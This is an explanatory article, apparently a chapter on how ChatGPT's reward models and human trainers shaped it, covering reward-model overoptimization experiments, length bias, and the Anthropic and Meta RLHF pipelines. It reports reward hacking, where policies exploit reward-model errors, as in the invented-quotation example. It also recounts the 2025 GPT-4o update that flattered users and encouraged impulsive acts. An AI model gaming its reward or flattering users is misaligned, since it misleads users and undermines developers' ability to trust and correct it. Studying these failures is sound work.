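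ChatGPT's refusals aren't evidence that Sama's labels trained the chatbot. Kantrowitz points out that ChatGPT refuses to write the kind of scenes that the workers helped to filter out, but the chatbot writes these refusals itself, and OpenAI staff have traced this behavior to raters' preferences. The detector may have blocked other replies.

There are two ways in which the belief could still be partly true. OpenAI could have used the detector during reinforcement learning, for example by replacing the reward $s(x,y)$ with

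$$s(x,y) - \lambda\, d(y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for toxic replies. Sama's labels would then have shaped the policy directly. Nobody has reported that OpenAI did this for ChatGPT, and InstructGPT's reward had no such term, so "the same methods" points slightly against it. OpenAI could also have hired trainers in Kenya through another company. Perrigo notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose the names of its outsourcing partners, but neither he nor Kantrowitz gives any evidence of such hiring.

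Some coverage described the work accurately. The Wall Street Journal called it an effort to "screen out descriptions of violence and sexual abuse" before the chatbot's release, in a summary line reproduced in Tech Worker Community Africa's *Recent Highlights & Global Press*. Using the correct term doesn't diminish the workers' contribution or the harm it did them. Okinyi told Kantrowitz that the job had led to insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife had left him. OpenAI released ChatGPT with a detector that these workers had helped to build, but no one has shown that the reward model was trained on their preferences.

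### How many people OpenAI hired

Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023) gives the best contemporary figure for the workforce. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported on 27 January that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors over the previous six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% labeled data, and the other 40% were programmers who created data for teaching models software engineering. OpenAI, which had about 375 employees at the time, declined to comment on its hiring.

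The six months run from late July 2022 to late January 2023, so ChatGPT launched about two thirds of the way through. If OpenAI hired at a steady pace, about 680 of the contractors started before the launch, including about 410 data labelers. But hiring may well have sped up after ChatGPT's success, which would make both numbers lower.

More importantly, Semafor doesn't connect the labelers to ChatGPT. It explains data labeling in general terms, with images, audio clips and self-driving cars as examples. OpenAI also had GPT-4 to prepare, which had finished pretraining in August 2022. Some of the 600 could have written conversations for ChatGPT, but they could equally have worked on GPT-4, image models or later versions of ChatGPT.

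The programmers' work is easier to identify. A developer in South America told Semafor about a five-hour unpaid test in which he explained in English how he would approach a coding problem, then wrote the solution. When he found a bug, he had to describe the problem and the correction, not just fix it. These explanations are demonstrations in the InstructGPT paper's sense, because a model can learn to imitate them. But Semafor links the work to Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and the developer was still waiting to hear whether he had the job two months after ChatGPT's release, so his test shows what OpenAI wanted for its next models but little about the original ChatGPT.

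A few dozen trainers could plausibly have ranked the responses and written the conversations for ChatGPT in 2022, as could several hundred in less time. If ranking one set of responses takes 20 minutes, the 33,207 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model would take about 11,000 hours, or seven weeks for 40 people working full-time. In nine months, the same team could have ranked more than five times as many. The 20 minutes is a guess, though Schulman has said that comparing two WebGPT answers could take half an hour. Writing the conversations would add to the total.

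Reports from 2026 describe a much larger operation. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) puts the number of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models at "thousands and thousands". OpenAI has also expanded human review of conversations beyond the trainers' own chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), citing leaked documents, reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve the models.

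The type of expertise has also changed. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* quotes a Business Insider report on Project Stagecraft, in which freelancers earn at least $50 an hour to create training material about occupations such as farming and commercial flying. That is more than three times the $15 in the reports about Savreux.

These accounts probably explain why people picture a huge workforce behind ChatGPT, but they concern models trained years after its launch. The rules about using AI may also have changed. In 2022, OpenAI gave trainers model-written suggestions to help them compose replies, while the contractors in Cox's 2026 report lost their jobs for using AI. This may be because OpenAI could choose and track its own suggestions, whereas a contractor who secretly lets another model do the ranking passes off that model's preferences as human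 ones.

### Why the choice of trainers matters

The reward model has no standard of quality beyond the choices in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group, not to "human values" in general. They add that the labelers' choices depended on the instructions, on being paid for the work and on who was paying.

PPO can also turn a small majority among the labelers into a nearly uniform habit in the model. If a share $q$ of labelers prefer response A to response B, the reward model minimizes its loss on that pair when

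$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With 60% preferring A, the difference is about 0.41. If training ran until the policy fully maximized the reward minus the KL penalty, it would multiply the original odds of A over B by

$$e^{(s_A - s_B)/\beta}$$

With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, that factor is more than 600 million. Real PPO runs stop far short of this limit, and the pretraining term also changes the result. Even so, training clearly pushes the model toward the majority's preference, and the finished model may show hardly any trace of what the 40% who chose B preferred.

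This makes the composition of the team important. If 70% of people in one country preferred a blunt answer to a diplomatic one, and only 30% in another country did, a team with three quarters of its members from the first country would favor the blunt answer by 60% to 40%. If three quarters came from the second country instead, the team would favor the diplomatic answer by the same margin, and PPO would train the model toward diplomatic answers, even with the same algorithm and instructions.

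The InstructGPT paper's test with labelers who had produced no training data suggests that the choice of individuals matters less than in this example. But those labelers came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence about people those vendors wouldn't have supplied. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that following the average labeler may be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority group, because that group's views might deserve more weight.

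OpenAI's own preferences matter too, because its researchers guided the labelers. InstructGPT's team was small enough that they could do much of this in a chat room. A team of several hundred would have had to rely more on written rules, which might make the ratings more uniform but would also give OpenAI's choices more influence over them. Outsiders don't know the size of ChatGPT's team or the rules it used in 2022, so they can't tell how much of the chatbot's manner came from the trainers' tastes and how much came from the company's.

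### What OpenAI discloses now

OpenAI has never described ChatGPT's trainers in as much detail as InstructGPT's labelers, and by one measure the company has become less transparent overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about building, releasing and monitoring their main models. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points from the previous year, while the average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Among the six companies the index has covered since it began in 2023, OpenAI dropped from second place to second-to-last.

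The decline may partly reflect a stricter test, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators. They moved data labor into a broader group of 12 indicators on acquiring data, which also covers licensed, synthetic and public data. The group includes whether companies name their main sources of new human-made data and describe the instructions they give to the people who make it. A company's total score doesn't show how it did on those points. The earlier editions addressed labor separately. In 2023, all ten companies were opaque about it, and in 2024 much of the new information came from companies stating that they used no such labor.

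Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI among the seven companies that submitted their own reports for the 2025 index. OpenAI's report covered o3, a reasoning model from 2025, so even complete answers about labor would not have identified the people who trained ChatGPT in 2022.

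## Evidence about ChatGPT's reward models

OpenAI never released the reward models it used to train the first ChatGPT. Outsiders know about them only from the chatbot's behavior, a few sentences in the launch post, and research papers that OpenAI staff wrote for other purposes.

### One reward model or several

In the launch post, OpenAI first writes "a reward model" and later "these reward models". The plural would fit repeated rounds with a new reward model in each. OpenAI could also have used several reward models at once and averaged their scores, which would make it harder for the policy to exploit one model's mistakes. Or it could have used different models to score different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, though John Schulman told Chauhan that separate ratings had barely improved results. The plural may also be a mistake, as the same paragraph changes tense partway through.

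OpenAI didn't say how many reward models it trained, and its wording doesn't show whether it trained a new one for each round, several at once, or several in each round. The difference matters to anyone trying to reproduce ChatGPT, because a new reward model for each round needs new rankings from people, while several models trained at once can learn from the same rankings.

### Two causes of long answers

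OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose". It attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues".

Suppose trainers rank a 150-word pancake recipe above a 50-word one because the longer recipe gives the quantities. The reward model learns to score longer recipes higher, and PPO pushes the policy toward 600 words. If trainers would dislike the 600-word recipe, the reward model has mispredicted their preferences, and the result is overoptimization. If they would still choose it but someone cooking wouldn't, the reward model predicts the trainers' preferences correctly and the problem is in their rankings.

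New rankings of the 600-word recipes would correct the overoptimization, but they would reinforce the bias toward long answers unless OpenAI also changed the trainers' instructions. Repeated rounds could therefore have reduced ChatGPT's overoptimization and still left it wordy.

OpenAI also wrote that false answers were hard to fix partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Nothing in the process checks facts. If two replies give different dates for a treaty, a trainer who doesn't look up the date may prefer the more confident reply.

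### The overoptimization experiments

OpenAI supported its remark about overoptimization by citing the 2020 summarization paper and a study that its own researchers had published the month before the launch. That study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), measured how real quality changes as training raises a reward model's score. Schulman and Hilton also appear in ChatGPT's acknowledgments.

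Measuring this with people would take a huge number of ratings, so the researchers let a large reward model stand in for them. They called it the "gold" model and used InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style prompts.
2. The gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and held back a tenth for testing.
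3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons.
4. They optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

For the last step, they used either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. They give an example with a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a very small proxy of 12 million parameters:

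| Answers sampled | Answer the proxy scored highest | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picks the right answer from ten, but from a hundred it picks one that scores highest because of the proxy's own errors. The last row also shows a weakness of the design, because the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do.

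Single questions are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. For PPO, the gold score $R$ fits

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, so this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. The score is back where it started at $e$ times that distance. In terms of KL, a policy that drifts about 7.4 times as far as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained.

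With a larger reward model, the gold score peaks at a higher KL. Gao and colleagues found that for PPO they could keep $\alpha$ the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL of 7.4. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL of 20.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this as a gap in their results. InstructGPT used at least 199,000 comparisons, far above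 the threshold, but the number used for ChatGPT is unknown.

The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are few to generalize from, but if that result holds more widely, ChatGPT's newer base model wouldn't by itself have made overoptimization worse.

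Surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with the poor ratings that Ouyang and colleagues got without a penalty, since a run of fixed length without one can go past the peak gold score. OpenAI could therefore have limited overoptimization in ChatGPT by choosing when to stop, even if the penalty was weak.

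"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also recommends training a new reward model on fresh human rankings in each round. If $k$ rounds share the distance $d$ equally, its formula predicts an extra gold score of $\beta d \ln k$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, splitting the distance to the peak into three rounds would raise the score from 1.36 to 2.85. The paper didn't test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. But Schulman, who cowrote the paper, had recommended a new reward model per round only weeks before the launch post referred to "these reward models", so the phrase most likely means one per round.

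The gold model can't show what happens when people's rankings differ from what they actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as the study's main limitation. Trainers' preference for long answers is one example. The researchers do mention in a footnote that, in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better, so OpenAI had seen the same fault in ChatGPT's predecessor.

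### Length as a shortcut

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of RLHF's apparent benefit is just length. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on three public datasets: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, in which people judged answers to questions; Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-made preferences. They then replaced the learned reward with one that measured only length:

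$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when a response $y$ reaches the target length $L$, whatever it contains. The win rates below are against the model before PPO:

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO with the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
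| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Share of the learned reward's gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The judges were language models from OpenAI's API, which may also favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped by keeping the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the policy's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

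The WebGPT results are the most relevant because Schulman traced ChatGPT back to that project. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, so a mild preference among raters had become a strong one in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons and were most confident on those where the preferred answer was the longer one.

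Removing the bias was difficult. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Balancing worked well on Stack Exchange, where PPO produced shorter answers and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time.

These were small models with at most 100,000 comparisons, so the percentages don't carry over to ChatGPT. But the study makes OpenAI's explanation of the wordiness believable, and it suggests that ChatGPT could have learned to write long answers even if trainers didn't strongly prefer them.

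Later methods have not eliminated the problem. Some developers now train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality with this approach, even after correcting for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds length bias in recent reward models, including some trained to have none, with rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37.

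### Did the reward model have 6 billion parameters?

InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, and ChatGPT's may have been the same size. OpenAI said it used "the same methods", and the InstructGPT team's reasons for choosing that size, stable training and lower cost, still applied in late 2022. In October of that year, Gao and colleagues were still using the 6-billion-parameter model as their large reward model.

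But size isn't part of a method, so OpenAI could have changed the reward model's size and still called the methods the same, as it did when it changed the base model. The old reward model also came from GPT-3, whose limit of about 2,000 tokens was too short for long conversations. And by the launch, Schulman's experiments had shown that larger reward models can take more optimization before quality falls, which was a reason to build a bigger one.

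OpenAI later abandoned the fixed size, at least in research. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. The policies and reward models for every version of CriticGPT and ChatGPT in the study started from the same checkpoint, so the reward models were essentially the same size as the policies. These were GPT-4-type models, so we can't infer from them what OpenAI did in 2022, and the 6 billion figure is still a guess for ChatGPT. But they do show that OpenAI didn't treat that size as permanent.

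### ChatGPT preference data in later papers

A year after ChatGPT's launch, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used some of its preference data in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had a small model label data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. One of their three tasks was to predict which ChatGPT reply a person preferred.

Their appendix has the clearest description of the data's format. Each item contains a conversation that ends with a user's message, two replies to that message, and a label for the reply the person chose. The reward model works like InstructGPT's, but takes a conversation in place of the prompt, as the launch post implied but didn't state. The researchers also trained the model for one pass over the data, as the InstructGPT team did.

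Other details weren't in the launch post. The comparisons came from "a mixture of multiple datasets", and some items began with a single request instead of a conversation. Replies could come from people or from stronger models, whereas in 2022 OpenAI had described only replies sampled from the chatbot. The researchers don't list the datasets or give their sizes and dates. They write "reward models" in the plural, but ChatGPT had gone through several versions by then, so the plural doesn't show whether the original version used more than one.

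The experiment also says something about how hard these preferences are to learn. Burns and colleagues trained a small reward model on half of the human comparisons, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it learns from human labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, a student at 61% has recovered 10% of the gap. Students typically recovered about that much on ChatGPT data, and almost never more than 20%. On standard language tests, the largest students often recovered more than half. The researchers list the reason for this difference as an open question. Trainers' preferences may depend on instructions and tastes that a model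 can't work out from a rough imitation of those preferences. If so, the original human rankings would be hard to replace.

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on a large subset of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

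The 24% covers only answers that the critic had already flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the "flawless" ratings were wrong. A reviewer who reads a persuasive critique can also come to see a fault that isn't there. But the results show that two people can agree on an answer and both miss the same error. Measuring how often labelers agree, which is the usual check on their work, wouldn't detect that error, and the reward model would learn to reward it.

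For CriticGPT, the researchers found a partial substitute for the missing source of truth. They paid contractors to insert bugs into code, describe the bugs, and then rank critiques of that code, so the contractors knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. Raters agreed less often about critiques of unmodified code, and critic models trained only on those rankings did much worse. The researchers suspect that the noisier rankings produced a worse reward model.

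"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also describes CriticGPT's RLHF pipeline as similar to ChatGPT's. OpenAI collected comparisons over several months and many versions of the model, then merged them into one training set. Jan Leike, a coauthor, had described ChatGPT's preference data in much the same way to the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, so OpenAI may well have merged the rankings from the original ChatGPT's rounds of training too.

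Neither paper shows what data OpenAI used for the November 2022 ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the product's name, but by 2024 it had replaced the model, hired more contractors and rewritten their guidelines. McAleese and colleagues note that the production ChatGPT in their study had significantly more data and compute than their research models. Some of the 2022 rankings may be in the two papers' datasets, but outsiders can't tell which results depend on them.

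### The 2025 sycophancy account

OpenAI gave its fullest public description of ChatGPT's rewards after an update to GPT-4o, a later model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

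In the second account, OpenAI wrote that it trains with "reward signals from a variety of sources", and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The signals concern whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users like them. OpenAI gave no formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

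Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.2, while a signal learned from user ratings gives them 0.3 and 1.0. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user-rating signal 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.86 to 0.36. If the signals stay the same but the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.68 to 0.58.

OpenAI believes that something like this happened. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together with other changes this weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or test results for each change.

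It is less clear how OpenAI had used the ratings before. In the first post, OpenAI wrote that it teaches models by incorporating user signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Ryan Lowe, who had left the company, took the second post to mean that this was the first additional reward based on the ratings, according to a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. Willison read it the same way and was surprised. Both posts can be accurate if OpenAI had earlier used the ratings for something else, such as finding bad replies for trainers to correct. The original ChatGPT can't have learned from the public's ratings, because the public had no access to it until training was over.

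The 2025 account is more informative than the launch post about what OpenAI rewards, but less informative about how it collects the data:

| | Launch post, 2022 | Sycophancy account, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rewards | "A reward model", then "these reward models" | Several signals, one of them primary |
| What they measure | Trainers' rankings of quality | Correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with published rules, users' approval |
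| How they combine | Not stated | By weights, with no values given |
| How people's judgments were collected | Trainers ranked alternatives to a randomly chosen message | Thumbs ratings for one signal, otherwise not stated |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | PPO | Not named |
| Sizes of reward models and datasets | Not stated | Not stated |
| Checks before release | Not described | Automated tests, expert testing, safety evaluations and trials with a small share of users |

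OpenAI's use of several reward signals in 2025 doesn't show that it used several reward models at once in 2022. A signal can also come from something other than a reward model, such as a program that checks the answer to a math problem.

OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". Even with test results, its staff underestimated how much a new source of ratings would alter the chatbot. OpenAI may also have underestimated the effect of the "slight differences" it described in 2022.

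## Experiments by others on chat data, repeated rounds and PPO

OpenAI didn't disclose how many rounds of training ChatGPT went through, how much conversational data it used or how much PPO improved the model. Other groups have published experiments on all three questions, including Anthropic and Meta, which were building similar assistants. The results show what these steps usually do, but not what OpenAI did. Most date from 2022 and 2023 and come from models far weaker than those of 2026.

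### Why a reward model goes out of date

As PPO changes the policy, the reward model has to score kinds of response that it has rarely seen. Its average error therefore depends on which policy is writing:

$$\text{average error} = \sum_k p_k e_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the policy's responses that are of kind $k$, and $e_k$ is the number of points by which the reward model overrates that kind.

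Suppose one in a thousand of the old policy's responses ends with an invented quotation. The reward model was trained on few of these and scores them two points too high, but it scores everything else correctly. Its average error on the old policy's responses is 0.002 points, too small for an accuracy test to reveal. PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely, so invented quotations become more common. Once half the responses end with one, the reward model's average error is one point.

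If labelers rank responses from the new policy, they will see the quotations constantly and can mark them down. The next policy may then exploit a different error, so developers repeat the process. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, gives a related reason to repeat it. The first comparisons come from a model whose responses mostly deserve low scores, so the reward model is least reliable on very good responses.

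### Anthropic's weekly updates

Seven months before ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic described an assistant that it had updated about once a week. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk to models with 52 billion parameters and choose between two replies at each turn. They collected three sets of comparisons:

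| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to imitate its own behavior under a prompt for a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

For each update, Anthropic's researchers collected comparisons on their best current policies and added them to all the earlier ones. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy rather than continuing to train the old ones. In its launch post, OpenAI did not specify whether it combined new comparisons with earlier ones for ChatGPT, or whether it trained new models for each update. Anthropic also used several versions of the policy at once, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied and the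 new comparisons might have become too similar.

The comparisons got harder as the replies improved. The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh comparisons helped by training two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One had only comparisons from the first set, while the other had about 15,000 from each of the three sets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with all three, so the improvement didn't come from having more data.

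This is the best early evidence that updating the comparisons works, but it has two weaknesses. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably got better, which could have made the later comparisons more useful regardless of which model wrote the replies. A third of the mixture came from picking the best of several samples, without reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows the value of comparing better replies, but only partly the value of repeated PPO.

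In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues wrote that training in repeated rounds was widely reported to beat training on a fixed set of comparisons by a large margin. Most open-source projects still used fixed sets, partly because they couldn't afford new human feedback for every round. This fits John Schulman's view that outsiders would have needed several rounds to come close to ChatGPT.

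### The five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta published a fuller record the year after ChatGPT's launch. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive RLHF versions of a chat model with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers began with 27,540 demonstrations and then stopped collecting them. In a close check of 180 examples, they found that the model's responses were often as good as those people had written, so they put more of the annotation work into comparisons.

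Those 1,418,091 comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, and more than half of the total came in the final four weeks. The dialogues averaged 3.9 turns. As the models improved, annotators more often marked the better response as only negligibly better or said they were unsure.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because one model may struggle to learn both. The safety model predicted 64.5% of choices in safety comparisons but only 56.2% in helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness model scored 62.8% and 63.2%, so on safety it was nearly as accurate as the specialist. Before some rescaling, Meta combined the two scores like this:

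$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} s_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a risky prompt or } s_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ s_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reply to a request for a bread recipe would normally get its helpfulness score, but the safety score would replace it if the reply looked unsafe. Anthropic instead trained single reward models on both helpfulness and safety comparisons.

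Through the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to each prompt and the developers fine-tune it on the response that the reward model scores highest. This is close to FeedME, except that in FeedME labelers select the responses. Meta then ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model for 200 to 400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 responses, compared with 256,000 episodes for InstructGPT.

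The researchers trained the third version only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhymes. They say that including the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but they give no figures. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT in several rounds, it also had to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds, and the choice could have affected skills that nobody was targeting.

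Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. Those scores may have been biased toward Llama 2-Chat, because the same reward models had helped to train it. Human raters found the final version about as helpful as a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties, which leaves 32.5% losses. The prompts they used included no coding or reasoning.

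The versions of Llama 2-Chat differed in their data, reward models and sometimes training method, so their progress doesn't show how much repeating the rounds contributed. Anthropic's experiment was much smaller but is better evidence on that point.

### How much dialogue data is enough?

Liam Fedus said that adding "some conversational data" had a big effect on ChatGPT. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the amount could have been very small. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no dialogues and no reinforcement learning. The model could still hold a coherent conversation, and 45.2% of its responses in ten test chats were excellent. Adding 30 handmade dialogues to the training data raised the share to 76.1%.

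The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the test used only ten chats and one bad reply can spoil the ones after it. An improvement is believable, since the model had already seen many conversations in pretraining and may only have needed to learn which kind to produce. The result also makes it more plausible that about 30 examples were enough to correct ChatGPT's false claims about its abilities, as Schulman remembered.

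Meta's experience shows that the content of the dialogues matters as well. Its early RLHF models forgot instructions such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns, even though their comparison data already contained many multi-turn dialogues. The researchers therefore made special training dialogues, using a method they called Ghost Attention:

1. They attached the instruction to every user message in a conversation.
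2. The latest RLHF model wrote replies with the instruction in view.
3. They deleted the instruction from every message except the first.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the result, excluding the earlier turns from the loss.

They then asked the model about a hobby or public figure assigned to it in the first message:

| Turn | Correct without Ghost Attention | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
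| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The training dialogues also used hobbies and public figures, so this was an easy test of the method. But the result shows that a model can learn from a large set of multi-turn comparisons and still lack a basic conversational skill. Even if OpenAI published how many conversations ChatGPT's trainers wrote, readers would still need to know what was in them.

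*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) concludes that the quantity of fine-tuning data matters more than its quality in multi-turn dialogue. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn test conversations, models fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples consistently beat models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000. But the two datasets also differ in topics and style, so the comparison can't isolate quantity. Even the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat beat 70-billion-parameter models that had only supervised fine-tuning on these datasets. Its training had included both dialogue and RLHF, and the scores don't show which helped more.

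*A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) cites work suggesting that standard supervised fine-tuning and RLHF can make a model worse at multi-turn conversation.

### Copying ChatGPT without its reward model

After ChatGPT's release, many developers collected its replies and fine-tuned open models to imitate them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 conversations that people had shared online, plus tens of thousands of other ChatGPT replies.

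Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best copy's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model improved the copies, but adding more imitation data didn't.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not its knowledge. In one example, a copy explains the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms in the same format as ChatGPT, but the copy's explanation is completely wrong. The raters weren't experts and missed errors like this.

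Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 trivia questions with answers, and a model trained on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on a similar test.

The study is good evidence that ChatGPT's abilities came largely from its base model, as Schulman implied when he said that an outsider would have needed GPT-3.5. It is weaker evidence about PPO, because the replies came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the copies may have picked up some of its effects. To find out what PPO added, someone would have to train the same base model with and without it.

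### PPO compared with simpler methods

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made that comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks one of 16 responses from the SFT model.

Best-of-16 uses a reward model without changing the policy, so it helps separate the benefit of a reward model from the effects of PPO. GPT-4 judged the outputs against reference answers.

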